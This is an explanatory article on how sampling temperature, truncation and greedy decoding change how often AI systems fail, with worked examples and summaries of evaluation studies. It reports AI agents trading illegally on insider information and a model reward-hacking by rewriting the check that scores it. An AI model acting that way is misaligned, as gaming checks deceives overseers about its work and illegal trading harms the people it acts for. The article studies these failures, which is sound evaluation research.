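# How Sampling Randomness Changes How Often AI Systems Fail

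## How AI systems choose at random, and what a failure rate is

Many artificial intelligence systems choose what to write or do partly at random. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Programs that play games or steer robots often choose their moves the same way. Most of these systems can also be set to always take the most probable option. Both methods use the same probabilities, but they can differ in how often the system does something its developers or users do not want.

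### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes how the network scores each possible next token. The network compresses the text so far into one long list of numbers and compares it with a list for each token. A better match gives the token a higher score.

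Researchers call this score a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Every token then has a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "For breakfast she had" and the vocabulary has only four tokens, "toast", "eggs", "cereal" and "soup", with logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives "toast" a probability of 64.4%, "eggs" 23.7%, "cereal" 8.7% and "soup" 3.2%.

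These probabilities come from training on a very large body of text and measure what is typical of that text. Aboulalaâ warns against reading them as a measure of correctness, because the training objective doesn't refer to the world. Later training, for example on human ratings of answers, changes the probabilities but not the mechanism. The most probable option, called the mode of the distribution, can therefore be a good or bad choice.

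### From probabilities to a token

Decoding is the step that uses the probabilities to pick a token. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into one piece per token, with each piece as long as the token's probability. The dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, and the token whose piece it hits comes next. Toast has the longest piece, but the dart still misses it in more than a third of throws. The system then adds the chosen token to the text, computes new probabilities for the longer text and repeats the process.

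Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. In principle this makes the model a fixed function of its prompt, as Beckers observes in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), but Atil, Aykent and colleagues found in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) that in practice the output can still vary between runs. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats greedy decoding as a draw from a distribution that puts all its probability on one token. On that view a deterministic system is a special case of a random one, so the same definitions can cover both.

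Other common methods change the lengths of the pieces before the throw. Temperature is a positive number by which the system divides every logit before applying the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the pieces more equal, and one below 1 lengthens the longest pieces at the expense of the rest. No token drops out entirely, however improbable it is. Truncation does remove improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable ones. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. After either kind of truncation the system scales up the surviving probabilities so that they again add up to 1. For the breakfast example the methods give these results:

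| Setting | toast | eggs | cereal | soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 45.5% | 27.6% | 16.7% | 10.2% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A drawback of top-k is that it keeps the same number of tokens, k, in every context. After "The capital of France is", one token holds nearly all the probability, so a large k also keeps many implausible ones. After "The story begins with", the same k may discard good words. Top-p adapts to the context, and Aboulalaâ describes it as the default in deployed chatbots, usually combined with temperature. Choosing the temperature is still largely a matter of trial and error for each application, according to *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of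 decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026).

Developers had a practical reason to adopt random draws. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and looks for the most probable whole, the output got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. When they drew from the unmodified probabilities, the output was incoherent and had almost nothing to do with unicorns. They traced the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together hold a noticeable share of the probability. Aboulalaâ uses 3% as an illustrative size for that share. At that rate, a 500-token text is almost certain to contain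 at least one token from the tail, and the model must then continue from it.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable text. For example, if the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and A has two equally probable continuations while B has only one, greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text of probability 0.3, although the text that starts with B has probability 0.4. Under random sampling, any particular text becomes rarer as it gets longer. If the most probable token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, a random draw reproduces the greedy text about once in 2,900 attempts. The greedy answer is not necessarily rare, because many different texts can express the same answer.

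### Policies, generators and seeds

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent's situation is its state, and its rule for choosing actions is its policy. *Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to the field distinguishes a deterministic policy, which gives one action for each state, from a stochastic policy, which assigns each action a probability and draws one at random. When the agent has a finite list of possible actions, as in an Atari game, the network produces a logit for each action, converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax, and draws an action. A language model also fits this description, with the text so far as its state and the next token as its action.

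Some actions are quantities, such as the force a robot applies at a joint. For these, the network typically computes an average action, and the policy adds random noise drawn from a bell curve. Without the noise, the agent takes the average action, which is also the mode.

An agent's environment can also be random. The same action in the same state may lead to different next states, and the starting state may vary between runs. It is simplest to treat this randomness as part of the input, so that "the draw" refers only to the system's own selections.

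The draw is usually not strictly random, because computers carry out fixed calculations. They use a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that computes a sequence of numbers with the statistical properties of random ones. *Using the seed* (2025), from the University of Vermont's programming textbook, explains that the algorithm starts from an input called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so it fixes every later draw.

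Beckers describes how the generator's number, which lies between 0 and 1, selects a token. The system goes through the tokens in a fixed order, adding up their probabilities, and stops at the first token where the running total exceeds the number. In the breakfast example at temperature 1, toast covers the range from 0 to 0.644 and eggs the range from 0.644 to 0.881, so a value of 0.71 selects eggs. Aboulalaâ describes another procedure, better suited to graphics processors, which adds a particular kind of random noise to each logit and takes the token with the highest total. The two procedures may select different tokens with the same seed, but over many seeds both select eggs 23.7% of the time. A probability describes results over many seeds, but a single run with a known seed has only one possible result.

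### Failure, p(x) and failure rate

A failure is an output or action that meets a stated definition of undesired behaviour. It might be a harmful answer, a leaked text, a fall off a cliff or an unsolved task. The definition must be stated first because the same output can be a failure under one definition and a success under another.

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a school maths problem. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the cost per class he attends is more than $10. How many classes can he miss? The correct answer is four, since six classes at $10 make $60. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered four under greedy decoding, but it did so by subtracting the price of a class ($6) from the number of classes (ten), which makes no sense and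 happens to give the right number. The response passes a test of the final answer but would fail a test of the reasoning.

Song and colleagues scored the final answer. They also drew 128 answers to the same karate question at temperature 1, and 89% were wrong. The per-input failure probability, p(x), is the chance that one random draw on input x is a failure, so these draws put p(x) for this question at an estimated 0.89. Under greedy decoding, p(x) can only be 0 or 1, and for this question it is 0.

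Repeated draws of this kind are easy to get from software. Wang notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) that a language model can answer the same question any number of times with no memory of earlier attempts, whereas a person cannot completely forget them. The draws are independent, so for a given input, the result of one does not change the probabilities for another.

The failure rate is the average of p(x) over the inputs that the system receives, weighted by how often each arrives. If a chatbot's p(x) is 0.001 on ordinary requests and 0.05 on difficult ones, and a tenth of requests are difficult, its failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.59%. If the difficult share rises to a fifth, the rate becomes 1.08%, even though the chatbot has not changed. A failure rate therefore depends on both the system and the inputs it receives. Engineers who test autonomous systems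 face the same dependence. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* separates searching for any sequence of disturbances that causes a failure from estimating the probability of failure. The estimate requires a model of how likely each sequence is.

### Two sources of variation

The number of failures in a batch of requests can vary because the inputs differ or because the system makes different random draws on the same inputs. Wang calls the first source data noise and the second prediction noise.

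A deterministic system has no prediction noise, but it still has a failure rate. Wang gives the example of a model that answers 100 true-or-false questions deterministically and gets 50 right. On each question p(x) is either 0 or 1, and the average is 0.5. A fresh set of 100 questions from the same pool would probably give a somewhat different count, with a standard deviation of five questions, even though the model makes no random choices. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a real model, failed on 16.5% of the 1,319 problems in the collection that contains the karate question when run with greedy decoding.

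Wang writes the total variance as the sum of the variance due to inputs and the variance due to draws. When each result is either failure (1) or success (0), the draws contribute the average of p(x) × (1 − p(x)), and the inputs contribute the variance of p(x) from one input to another. For example, two systems can both have a failure rate of 40% and a total variance of 0.24, but from different sources. The first draws at random and has p(x) = 0.2 on half of its inputs and 0.6 on the other half, so 0.20 of its variance comes from the draws and 0.04 from the inputs. The second is deterministic and always fails on 40% of its inputs, so all of its variance comes from the inputs. A user can't tell the systems apart by sending each a single request picked at random, but can by repeating a failed request, because the random system may succeed on the second attempt and the deterministic one will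 fail again.

### The question

To compare a system that draws its outputs with one that takes the mode, both must get the same inputs. For a language model that writes many tokens, "taking the mode" means greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. On each input x, the system that draws fails with probability p(x), and the system that takes the mode fails with probability 1 if the mode is a failure and 0 otherwise. Averaging each system's probabilities over the inputs gives its expected failure rate, which its observed rate would approach over a very long run of requests.

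A system that samples its actions at random can take an undesired action when a different action was most probable, or avoid an undesired action that was the most probable one. Sampling can therefore make the expected rate of a given undesired action higher or lower than it would be if the system always took the most probable action.

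## How temperature changes the probability of one undesired action

Sampling can raise or lower the rate of an undesired action, depending on how probable that action is compared with its alternatives. Temperature controls how much those differences in probability affect which action is chosen.

Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, prove that dividing the logits by the temperature, T, gives the same result as a calculation on the probabilities alone. An option with probability p gets the weight p^(1/T), and the system divides all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again:

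new probability of option i = p_i^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + p_2^(1/T) + … + p_n^(1/T))

Here the p's are the probabilities at temperature 1. The two methods agree because each probability is e to the power of its logit, divided by a number that is the same for every option. That number cancels when the weights are rescaled.

Suppose that a system has only two options, and that the undesired one has probability 0.1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the weights are 0.01 and 0.81, and the failure probability is 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. At T = 2 the exponent is one half. The weights are then the square roots, 0.316 and 0.949, and the failure probability is 25%. A failure that starts at 60% moves the other way:

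| Failure probability at T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1.2% | 0.015% | 0 |
| 60% | 55% | 69% | 84% | 100% |

Sampling at temperature T raises the ratio between any two options' probabilities to the power 1/T, however many other options there are. A ratio of 1 to 9 at T = 1 becomes 1 to 81 at T = 0.5 and 1 to 3 at T = 2.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that temperature never changes the order of the options by probability. The most probable option is therefore the same at every temperature. As T approaches zero, the probability of that option approaches 1, unless another option ties with it. As T grows without limit, the options approach equal probability, so the failure probability approaches the share of options that are failures, which is 50% when one of two options is a failure.

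### When an option gains

With more than two options, a failure that is not the most likely option can still become more probable as the temperature falls. A short derivation gives the condition for this.

Write b for 1/T, and L for the natural logarithm of an option's probability at temperature 1. L is zero for a certain option and more negative for less probable ones. The option's weight is e^(bL), so the logarithm of its new probability is bL minus the logarithm of the sum of all the weights. When b increases slightly, the first term changes at the rate L. The second changes at a rate equal to the average of L over all the options, with each option counted in proportion to its current probability. The difference is

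rate of change of the option's log-probability = L − current average of L

Mattei and Loureiro derive this using logits instead of L, which gives the same difference because the two differ only by a constant. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) differentiates with respect to T itself and gets the average minus the option's own value, divided by T². In both forms, as the temperature falls, an option's probability rises exactly when its log-probability is above the current average.

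That average rises as the temperature falls, because the more probable options get more weight. Mattei and Loureiro show that it rises at a rate equal to the variance of the logits. As the temperature falls, an option's probability can therefore change direction only once, from rising to falling. The most probable option's probability always rises and the least probable option's always falls, but the probability of an option in between may rise, fall, or rise and then fall.

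Suppose a system chooses among 27 tokens. One safe token has probability 0.40, the failure token has 0.35, and the 25 other safe tokens have 0.01 each.

| T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T = 0.1 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 35% | 43% | 37% | 21% | 0 |

At T = 1 the failure's log-probability is −1.05. The average is −1.89, because the 25 weak tokens, at −4.61 each, pull it down. Since the failure is above average, lowering the temperature initially makes it more likely. By T = 0.5 the weak tokens together hold less than 1% of the probability, and the average has risen to −1.01, just above the failure. Further cooling makes the failure less likely, as probability shifts to the one token that is more probable. The failure's probability peaks at 43.2%, at a temperature of about 0.57.

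This system's failure probability is 35% at temperature 1 and 0 with greedy decoding, but it is above 35% at T = 0.5. A developer who tested only the first two settings could easily assume that the probability at T = 0.5 lies between those two results.

### Failures with many wordings

So far we have assumed that the failure is a single option. But harmful answers usually come in many versions, and greedy decoding compares the probability of each option separately, without adding up the probabilities of options that mean the same thing.

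Suppose a system chooses in one step among seven complete answers. Six are harmful wordings with a probability of 0.10 each, and one is a refusal with a probability of 0.40. A random draw at temperature 1 fails 60% of the time. Greedy decoding always selects the refusal, because it is the most probable answer. At temperature 0.5, the weights are 0.01 for each harmful wording and 0.16 for the refusal, so the failure probability is 0.06/0.22, or 27%. At temperature 2, the failure probability is 75%.

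The single failure in the first table also started at 60%, but lowering the temperature raised it to 69% and then to 100%. The failure probability at temperature 1 is therefore not enough to predict the failure probability at a lower temperature. If the roles are swapped, so that one harmful answer has probability 0.40 and six differently worded refusals have 0.10 each, a random draw fails 40% of the time and greedy decoding always fails.

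Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, give a rule that covers such sets. They consider sharpening, which means raising the probability of each whole output to a power and rescaling. As the power increases, the average of any feature of the output changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that feature and the output's log-probability. If the feature is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and P is the current failure probability, the covariance works out as

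P × (1 − P) × (average L of failing outputs − average L of other outputs)

Sharpening therefore raises the failure rate when failing outputs have a higher average log-probability than the others. In the first example, the harmful wordings have a log-probability of −2.30 and the refusal has −0.92, so sharpening lowers the failure rate. Both averages change as the power increases, so the total probability of a set of failing outputs can switch between rising and falling more than once, unlike the probability of a single output.

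There is no general reason to expect the difference to favour good outputs. Zenn and Geiping compared several responses by the same model to the same prompt and found no consistent link between a response's probability and its correctness.

### One token at a time

Language models normally apply temperature to each token separately, and this can reverse the result of the seven-answer example. Suppose all six harmful answers begin with "Sure", the refusal begins with "Sorry", and the answers have the same probabilities as before. The first token is then "Sure" with probability 0.60 and "Sorry" with probability 0.40. Greedy decoding picks "Sure" and therefore always produces a harmful answer, even though the refusal is four times as probable as any single harmful answer. At T = 0.5, the first token is "Sure" 69% of the time, so the failure probability is 69%.

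If the seven answers all began with different tokens, and each first token determined the rest of the answer, the failure rate would be 0% under greedy decoding and 27% at temperature 0.5, as before. Both versions fail 60% of the time at temperature 1, so the difference comes only from where the harmful answers diverge.

Karan and Du (2025) explain the general difference in *Reasoning with Sampling*. The probability of a next token is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete texts that could follow from it. Token-by-token temperature raises this sum to the power 1/T, whereas sharpening whole answers raises each text's probability to that power before adding. For "Sure" at T = 0.5, the token-by-token weight is (6 × 0.1)² = 0.36, and the whole-answer weight is 6 × 0.1² = 0.06. Token-by-token cooling thus favours a token with many unlikely continuations over a token with one likely continuation.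 *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) similarly explains that the adjustment at each step does not account for how a token affects the likelihood of the tokens that follow.

Sharpening each token's probabilities and sharpening those of whole answers can give almost completely different results. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a different work from Karan and Du's of the same main title, proves this with two-token texts. One possible first token is less probable but has a single continuation, while the other is more probable but has many equally probable continuations. For example, suppose the first leads to a refusal with probability 1/11, and the second leads to 10,000 harmful wordings that share the remaining 10/11. At T = 0.5, token-by-token cooling produces a harmful answer 99% of the time, while sharpening whole answers by the same power does so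 1% of the time.

Sampling at a very low temperature can also differ a lot from greedy decoding. Mattei and Loureiro construct a small model that writes two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.01 if the first is 0, and with probability 0.51 if the first is 1. They use the model to show that the variety of the texts, measured by entropy, can increase as the temperature falls.

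In the same model, we can count a 1 in second place as a failure. The failure probability is then 30% at T = 2, 26.5% at T = 1, 27% at T = 0.5 and 36% at T = 0.1. Greedy decoding always writes 11, so it always fails, even though the safe text 00 is the most probable at T = 1, with a probability of 48.5%. Failure is less likely at T = 0.1 than under greedy decoding because of near-ties. When one token leads another by 51% to 49%, greedy decoding always picks the leading token, but sampling at T = 0.1 picks it only 60% of the time.

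Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a case in which a real model, Pythia 12B, fails by reproducing memorised text. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and checked whether it wrote the next 50. Greedy decoding matched the passage for 36 tokens, then left it and never returned, because the correct next token was only the second most probable. If it had taken that token, it would have completed the passage, because every later token in the passage was the most probable at its step. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step reproduced all 50 tokens 16.2% of the time. The memorised passage was also more probable as a whole than the greedy output.

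Always choosing the most probable whole answer would avoid this mismatch, but finding that answer can take an enormous amount of computation. Trauger and Tewari prove that any method that relies only on next-token probabilities and finds it for every distribution needs computation that grows exponentially with the length of the text. Looking a few tokens ahead takes less computation but does not always help, because for some distributions a longer lookahead misses the best output that a shorter one finds.

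Sharpening whole answers exactly is just as impractical, because rescaling the probabilities requires summing over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting the end of a draft from a random point and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its probability. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling* reports that such samplers do not accurately reproduce the intended distribution with realistic amounts of computing.

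### When the probability becomes exactly zero

Truncation can remove an improbable token, whereas a low temperature only makes it rarer. In the 27-token example, suppose the failure is one of the tokens with a probability of 0.01. At T = 0.5 its probability is 0.035%, and at T = 0.25 it is about one in four million. A system that faced this choice ten million times at T = 0.25 would still fail two or three times on average. Top-k sampling with k = 2 gives the token a probability of zero.

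Truncation makes every remaining token more probable. If the failure is the token with probability 0.35, top-k sampling with k = 2 raises that probability to 0.35/0.75, or about 0.467, which is higher than at any temperature without truncation. With k = 1, which is greedy decoding, it drops to zero.

In longer outputs, truncation makes a particular text impossible if it removes any of the text's tokens at the step where that token is needed. A failure that can be worded in many ways becomes impossible only if truncation rules out every wording. In the one-step version of the seven-answer example, top-k sampling with k = 3 keeps the refusal and two of the six harmful answers, which lowers the failure probability from 60% to 33%.

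### Averages over many inputs

A deployed system receives many different inputs, and sampling can fail more often than greedy decoding on some and less often on others. The sampled failure rate is the mean of p(x) over these inputs, and the greedy failure rate is the share of them on which the greedy output fails.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, each prompt has one failing output and one safe output. The failing output has a probability of 0.01 on 980 of the prompts and 0.8 on the other 20. Greedy decoding fails on those 20, a rate of 2.0%. Sampling at temperature 1 fails on an average of 980 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.8 = 25.8 prompts, a rate of 2.58%.

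Now suppose the failing output has a probability of 0.001 on 900 prompts and 0.6 on the other 100. Greedy decoding fails on those 100 prompts, or 10% of the total. Sampling fails on an average of 900 × 0.001 + 100 × 0.6 = 60.9 prompts, or 6.09%.

Sampling adds failures on prompts where the most likely action is safe and avoids some on prompts where it is a failure. In the first set, sampling adds 9.8 failures on the 980 easy prompts and avoids 4 on the 20 hard ones. In the second, it adds 0.9 and avoids 40. Sampling does worse than always choosing the most likely action when many prompts carry a small risk, and better when the system favors the failure only moderately on many prompts.

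Other temperatures give these failure rates for the same two sets:

| Prompts | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 at 0.01 and 20 at 0.8 | 10.3% | 2.58% | 1.89% | 2.0% |
| 900 at 0.001 and 100 at 0.6 | 8.3% | 6.09% | 6.92% | 10% |

In both sets, greedy decoding fails more often than sampling at the best temperature in the row. In the first set, T = 0.5 nearly eliminates failures on the easy prompts, while the hard prompts still succeed about 6% of the time. Greedy decoding removes the few remaining failures on the easy prompts but loses the successes on the hard ones. As the temperature decreases, the failure probability on each prompt either only rises or only falls, but the average over prompts falls and then rises.

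*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) studies success rates averaged over tasks in this way. For a single attempt, a small change in temperature shifts the average by the mean of its effects on the individual tasks, so gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others. Mattei and Loureiro give a related warning about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A higher temperature spreads out the probabilities for each input, but not necessarily the overall proportions of the categories.

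With two options per prompt, sampling at temperature 1 can at most halve the greedy failure rate, because the mode can be a failure only if p(x) is at least 0.5. The harm from sampling has no similar limit. If every prompt had a p(x) of 0.49, greedy decoding would never fail and sampling would fail 49% of the time. A test that uses only greedy decoding would miss all of these failures. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found the same problem in real models that appeared to have forgotten certain information when tested with greedy decoding.

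When there are more than two possible outputs, p(x) no longer determines whether greedy decoding fails. In the karate question from the previous section, the greedy answer was right even though 89% of random draws were wrong. If one harmful answer has probability 0.40 and six refusals have probability 0.10 each, most random draws are safe but the greedy answer is harmful. An evaluator who knows p(x) for every prompt would still have to run greedy decoding to learn its failure rate.

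## Measured effects of decoding settings on language-model failures

Sampling can raise or lower a failure rate, so its effect on a particular model has to be measured. Researchers usually send the same prompts to a model at several temperatures, including 0, and count the failures at each. They have done this with maths problems, harmful requests, software repairs and memorised text. Failure rates rose with temperature in some experiments and fell in others, and for some models temperature made almost no difference.

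### Where sampling raised the failure rate

Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1, without truncation, on seven chat models. Sampling made all seven fail more often on both tests with definite solutions. One was the school maths collection that contains the karate question, and the other was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The table gives failure rates for four of the models, with the sampled rates averaged over 128 answers per problem:

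| Model | Maths, greedy | Maths, sampled | Programming, greedy | Programming, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 15.5% | 16.2% | 10.4% | 15.9% |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 14.6% | 18.3% | 35.4% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 16.5% | 28.0% | 32.3% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.4% | 35.6% | 41.5% | 68.2% |

Programs are especially sensitive to sampling because one wrong token can stop them from running. Sampling changed every model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test by less than three points, which Song and colleagues attribute to the small range of possible answers. Six of the seven models did slightly better with sampling on AlpacaEval, which compares open-ended answers with those of another model. The models are from 2024, and most are small.

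The failure rate increased less for harmful requests. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeatedly sent the same safety and security prompts to Gemma-3N-E4B-it, a small Google model. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a collection sorted by type of risk. A shorter companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, specifies 100 answers for each prompt at each temperature. About 5.5% of answers failed at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

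Those percentages include gibberish as well as harmful answers, because Broadwater counted every answer that a second model did not label safe and coherent. High temperatures tend to produce more incoherent text, so some of the 2.1-point increase may be nonsense rather than dangerous advice. Broadwater ran this first study on a single model to choose settings for a larger comparison, and does not offer it as an estimate of risk in general use.

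Scholten and colleagues separately measured toxicity using 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection, three small open models, and a classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is toxic. For one request, they drew 1,024 answers from each model, and the average toxicity was higher than that of the greedy answer for all three models. Across all 100 requests, they calculated upper confidence limits on the chance of a toxic answer, which also showed risks that greedy testing had missed. The direct comparison of averages is based on very few requests, because the results for all 100 are upper limits rather than averages.

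In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) found a much larger increase when they tested AI agents that had the opportunity to trade illegally on inside information. DeepSeek V3.1's violation rate rose from 5.3% at temperature 0 to 53.3% at 0.6, and Qwen3 235B's rose from 1.7% to about 30%. Rates for other models barely changed.

Such a jump has two plausible explanations. The decision may be nearly tied, with the legal option slightly ahead, so that greedy decoding almost always picks the legal option and sampling picks it about half the time. Alternatively, random differences in the text the agent writes before deciding may lead it to different decisions. Rewording the scenario without changing its meaning had a larger effect than temperature, shifting the violation rate by up to 88.7 percentage points.

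### Where sampling lowered the failure rate

Sampling helped one model with longer programming tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the repair. The agent works in many steps, reading files and running commands through a scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools.

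Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. They ran every combination ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature that the model's developers recommend, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The average shares of tasks solved included:

| Model and scaffold | At recommended temperature | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (T = 1.0) | 20.4% |
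| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (T = 1.0) | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (T = 0.6) | 22.3% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (T = 0.2) | 63.8% |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (T = 0.2) | 35.4% |

Sampling cut DeepSWE-preview's failure rate, measured as the share of tasks left unsolved, from 79.6% to 68.6% with nano-agent and from 80.8% to 65.6% with R2E-Gym.

With identical settings, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model, scaffold and temperature, so a difference of two or three points between single runs could easily be chance. Results varied even at temperature 0, because the computation is not perfectly repeatable. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of tasks at temperature 1, and between 18.2% and 21.4% at temperature 0. These ranges are far apart, so the 11-point difference between the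 two temperatures is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Small differences in wording can decide whether an agent succeeds. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens. One run then planned to "search for" a piece of code, and the other planned to "check" the source code. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the problem.

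This example shows how one token can change the outcome, but not why randomness helped DeepSWE-preview on average. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration, because sampling lets the agent try different approaches. Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own sampled outputs, so greedy decoding may lead it into situations that were rare in training.

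DeepSWE-preview's results also varied a lot between attempts at the same task. With R2E-Gym at temperature 1, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. For many tasks, p(x) was therefore well away from both 0 and 1.

#### Reward hacking

Sampling can also reduce reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another that checks the solution. It can cheat by changing the numbers or rewriting the check so that it always passes. The researchers verify the arithmetic separately, so they can count every answer that passes the model's version of the check without solving the original puzzle.

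Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was first trained on 15,599 example answers, about 1.2% of which cheated, and then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for passing the check. The finished model cheated 96.3% of the time under greedy decoding and 85.0% at temperature 1. When it cheated, it nearly always did so by rewriting the check. A higher failure rate under greedy decoding is expected when the failure is the model's most likely output.

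Reward hacking fell by 11 points, but honest solutions may have risen by less. A sampled program with an error would fail the check, and Khalifa and colleagues would then not count it as reward hacking.

#### Incoherent answers

A similar issue affects Broadwater's larger comparison, which tested four models on about 90 prompts at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Three of the models, GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, failed at roughly the same rate at all three temperatures. The failure rate of the fourth, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

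At temperature 0, 6.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers were gibberish, and only about 1.7% were harmful or failed to refuse. Eliminating every answer in the second group would account for less than two points of the five-point drop at the higher temperature, so most of the drop must have come from fewer gibberish answers. Greedy decoding can make a model repeat itself over and over, and sampling may have reduced this repetition.

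The choice of prompts also mattered more than temperature. At temperature 0, Gemma 3N E4B failed on 5.5% of answers in the first study and 19.5% in the second, which used different prompts.

#### Refusals

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured both how often models comply with harmful requests and how consistently they respond to each one. He sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five seeds at each, and collected 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A prompt "flips" at a given temperature if its five responses do not all receive the same label. The share of prompts that flipped was:

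| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Some prompts flip even at temperature 0, partly because of small numerical differences between runs and partly because the judge is inconsistent.

More prompts flipped at higher temperatures, but full compliance was lowest at temperature 1. It was 3.0% there, compared with an average of roughly 6% over all four temperatures implied by Larsen's label counts. These results can both hold because flips measure disagreement between responses, while the compliance rate is an average over them.

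Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts. At temperature 0, it always complies with four and always refuses the rest, so its compliance rate is 4% and no prompt flips. At temperature 1, it complies 15% of the time on 20 of the prompts and never on the others, so its compliance rate falls to 3%. But five responses to one of those 20 prompts have a 56% chance of including both a refusal and a compliance, so about 11 prompts flip.

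Some flips are only between refusals and partial answers. Over all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, an average of 24.9% of prompts received more than one label, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals.

Larsen suggests that compliance may have dropped at temperature 1 because the models wrote less coherent text that did not really address the request. If so, the lower rate does not mean the models had become safer. His judge had no label for gibberish, so it could label an incoherent answer a refusal. Broadwater would have counted the same answer as a failure. The two studies could therefore report opposite effects of temperature even if the models behaved identically.

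The variation was concentrated in certain kinds of request. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses received the same label. Of the 112 copyright-related prompts, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. He sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are approximate.

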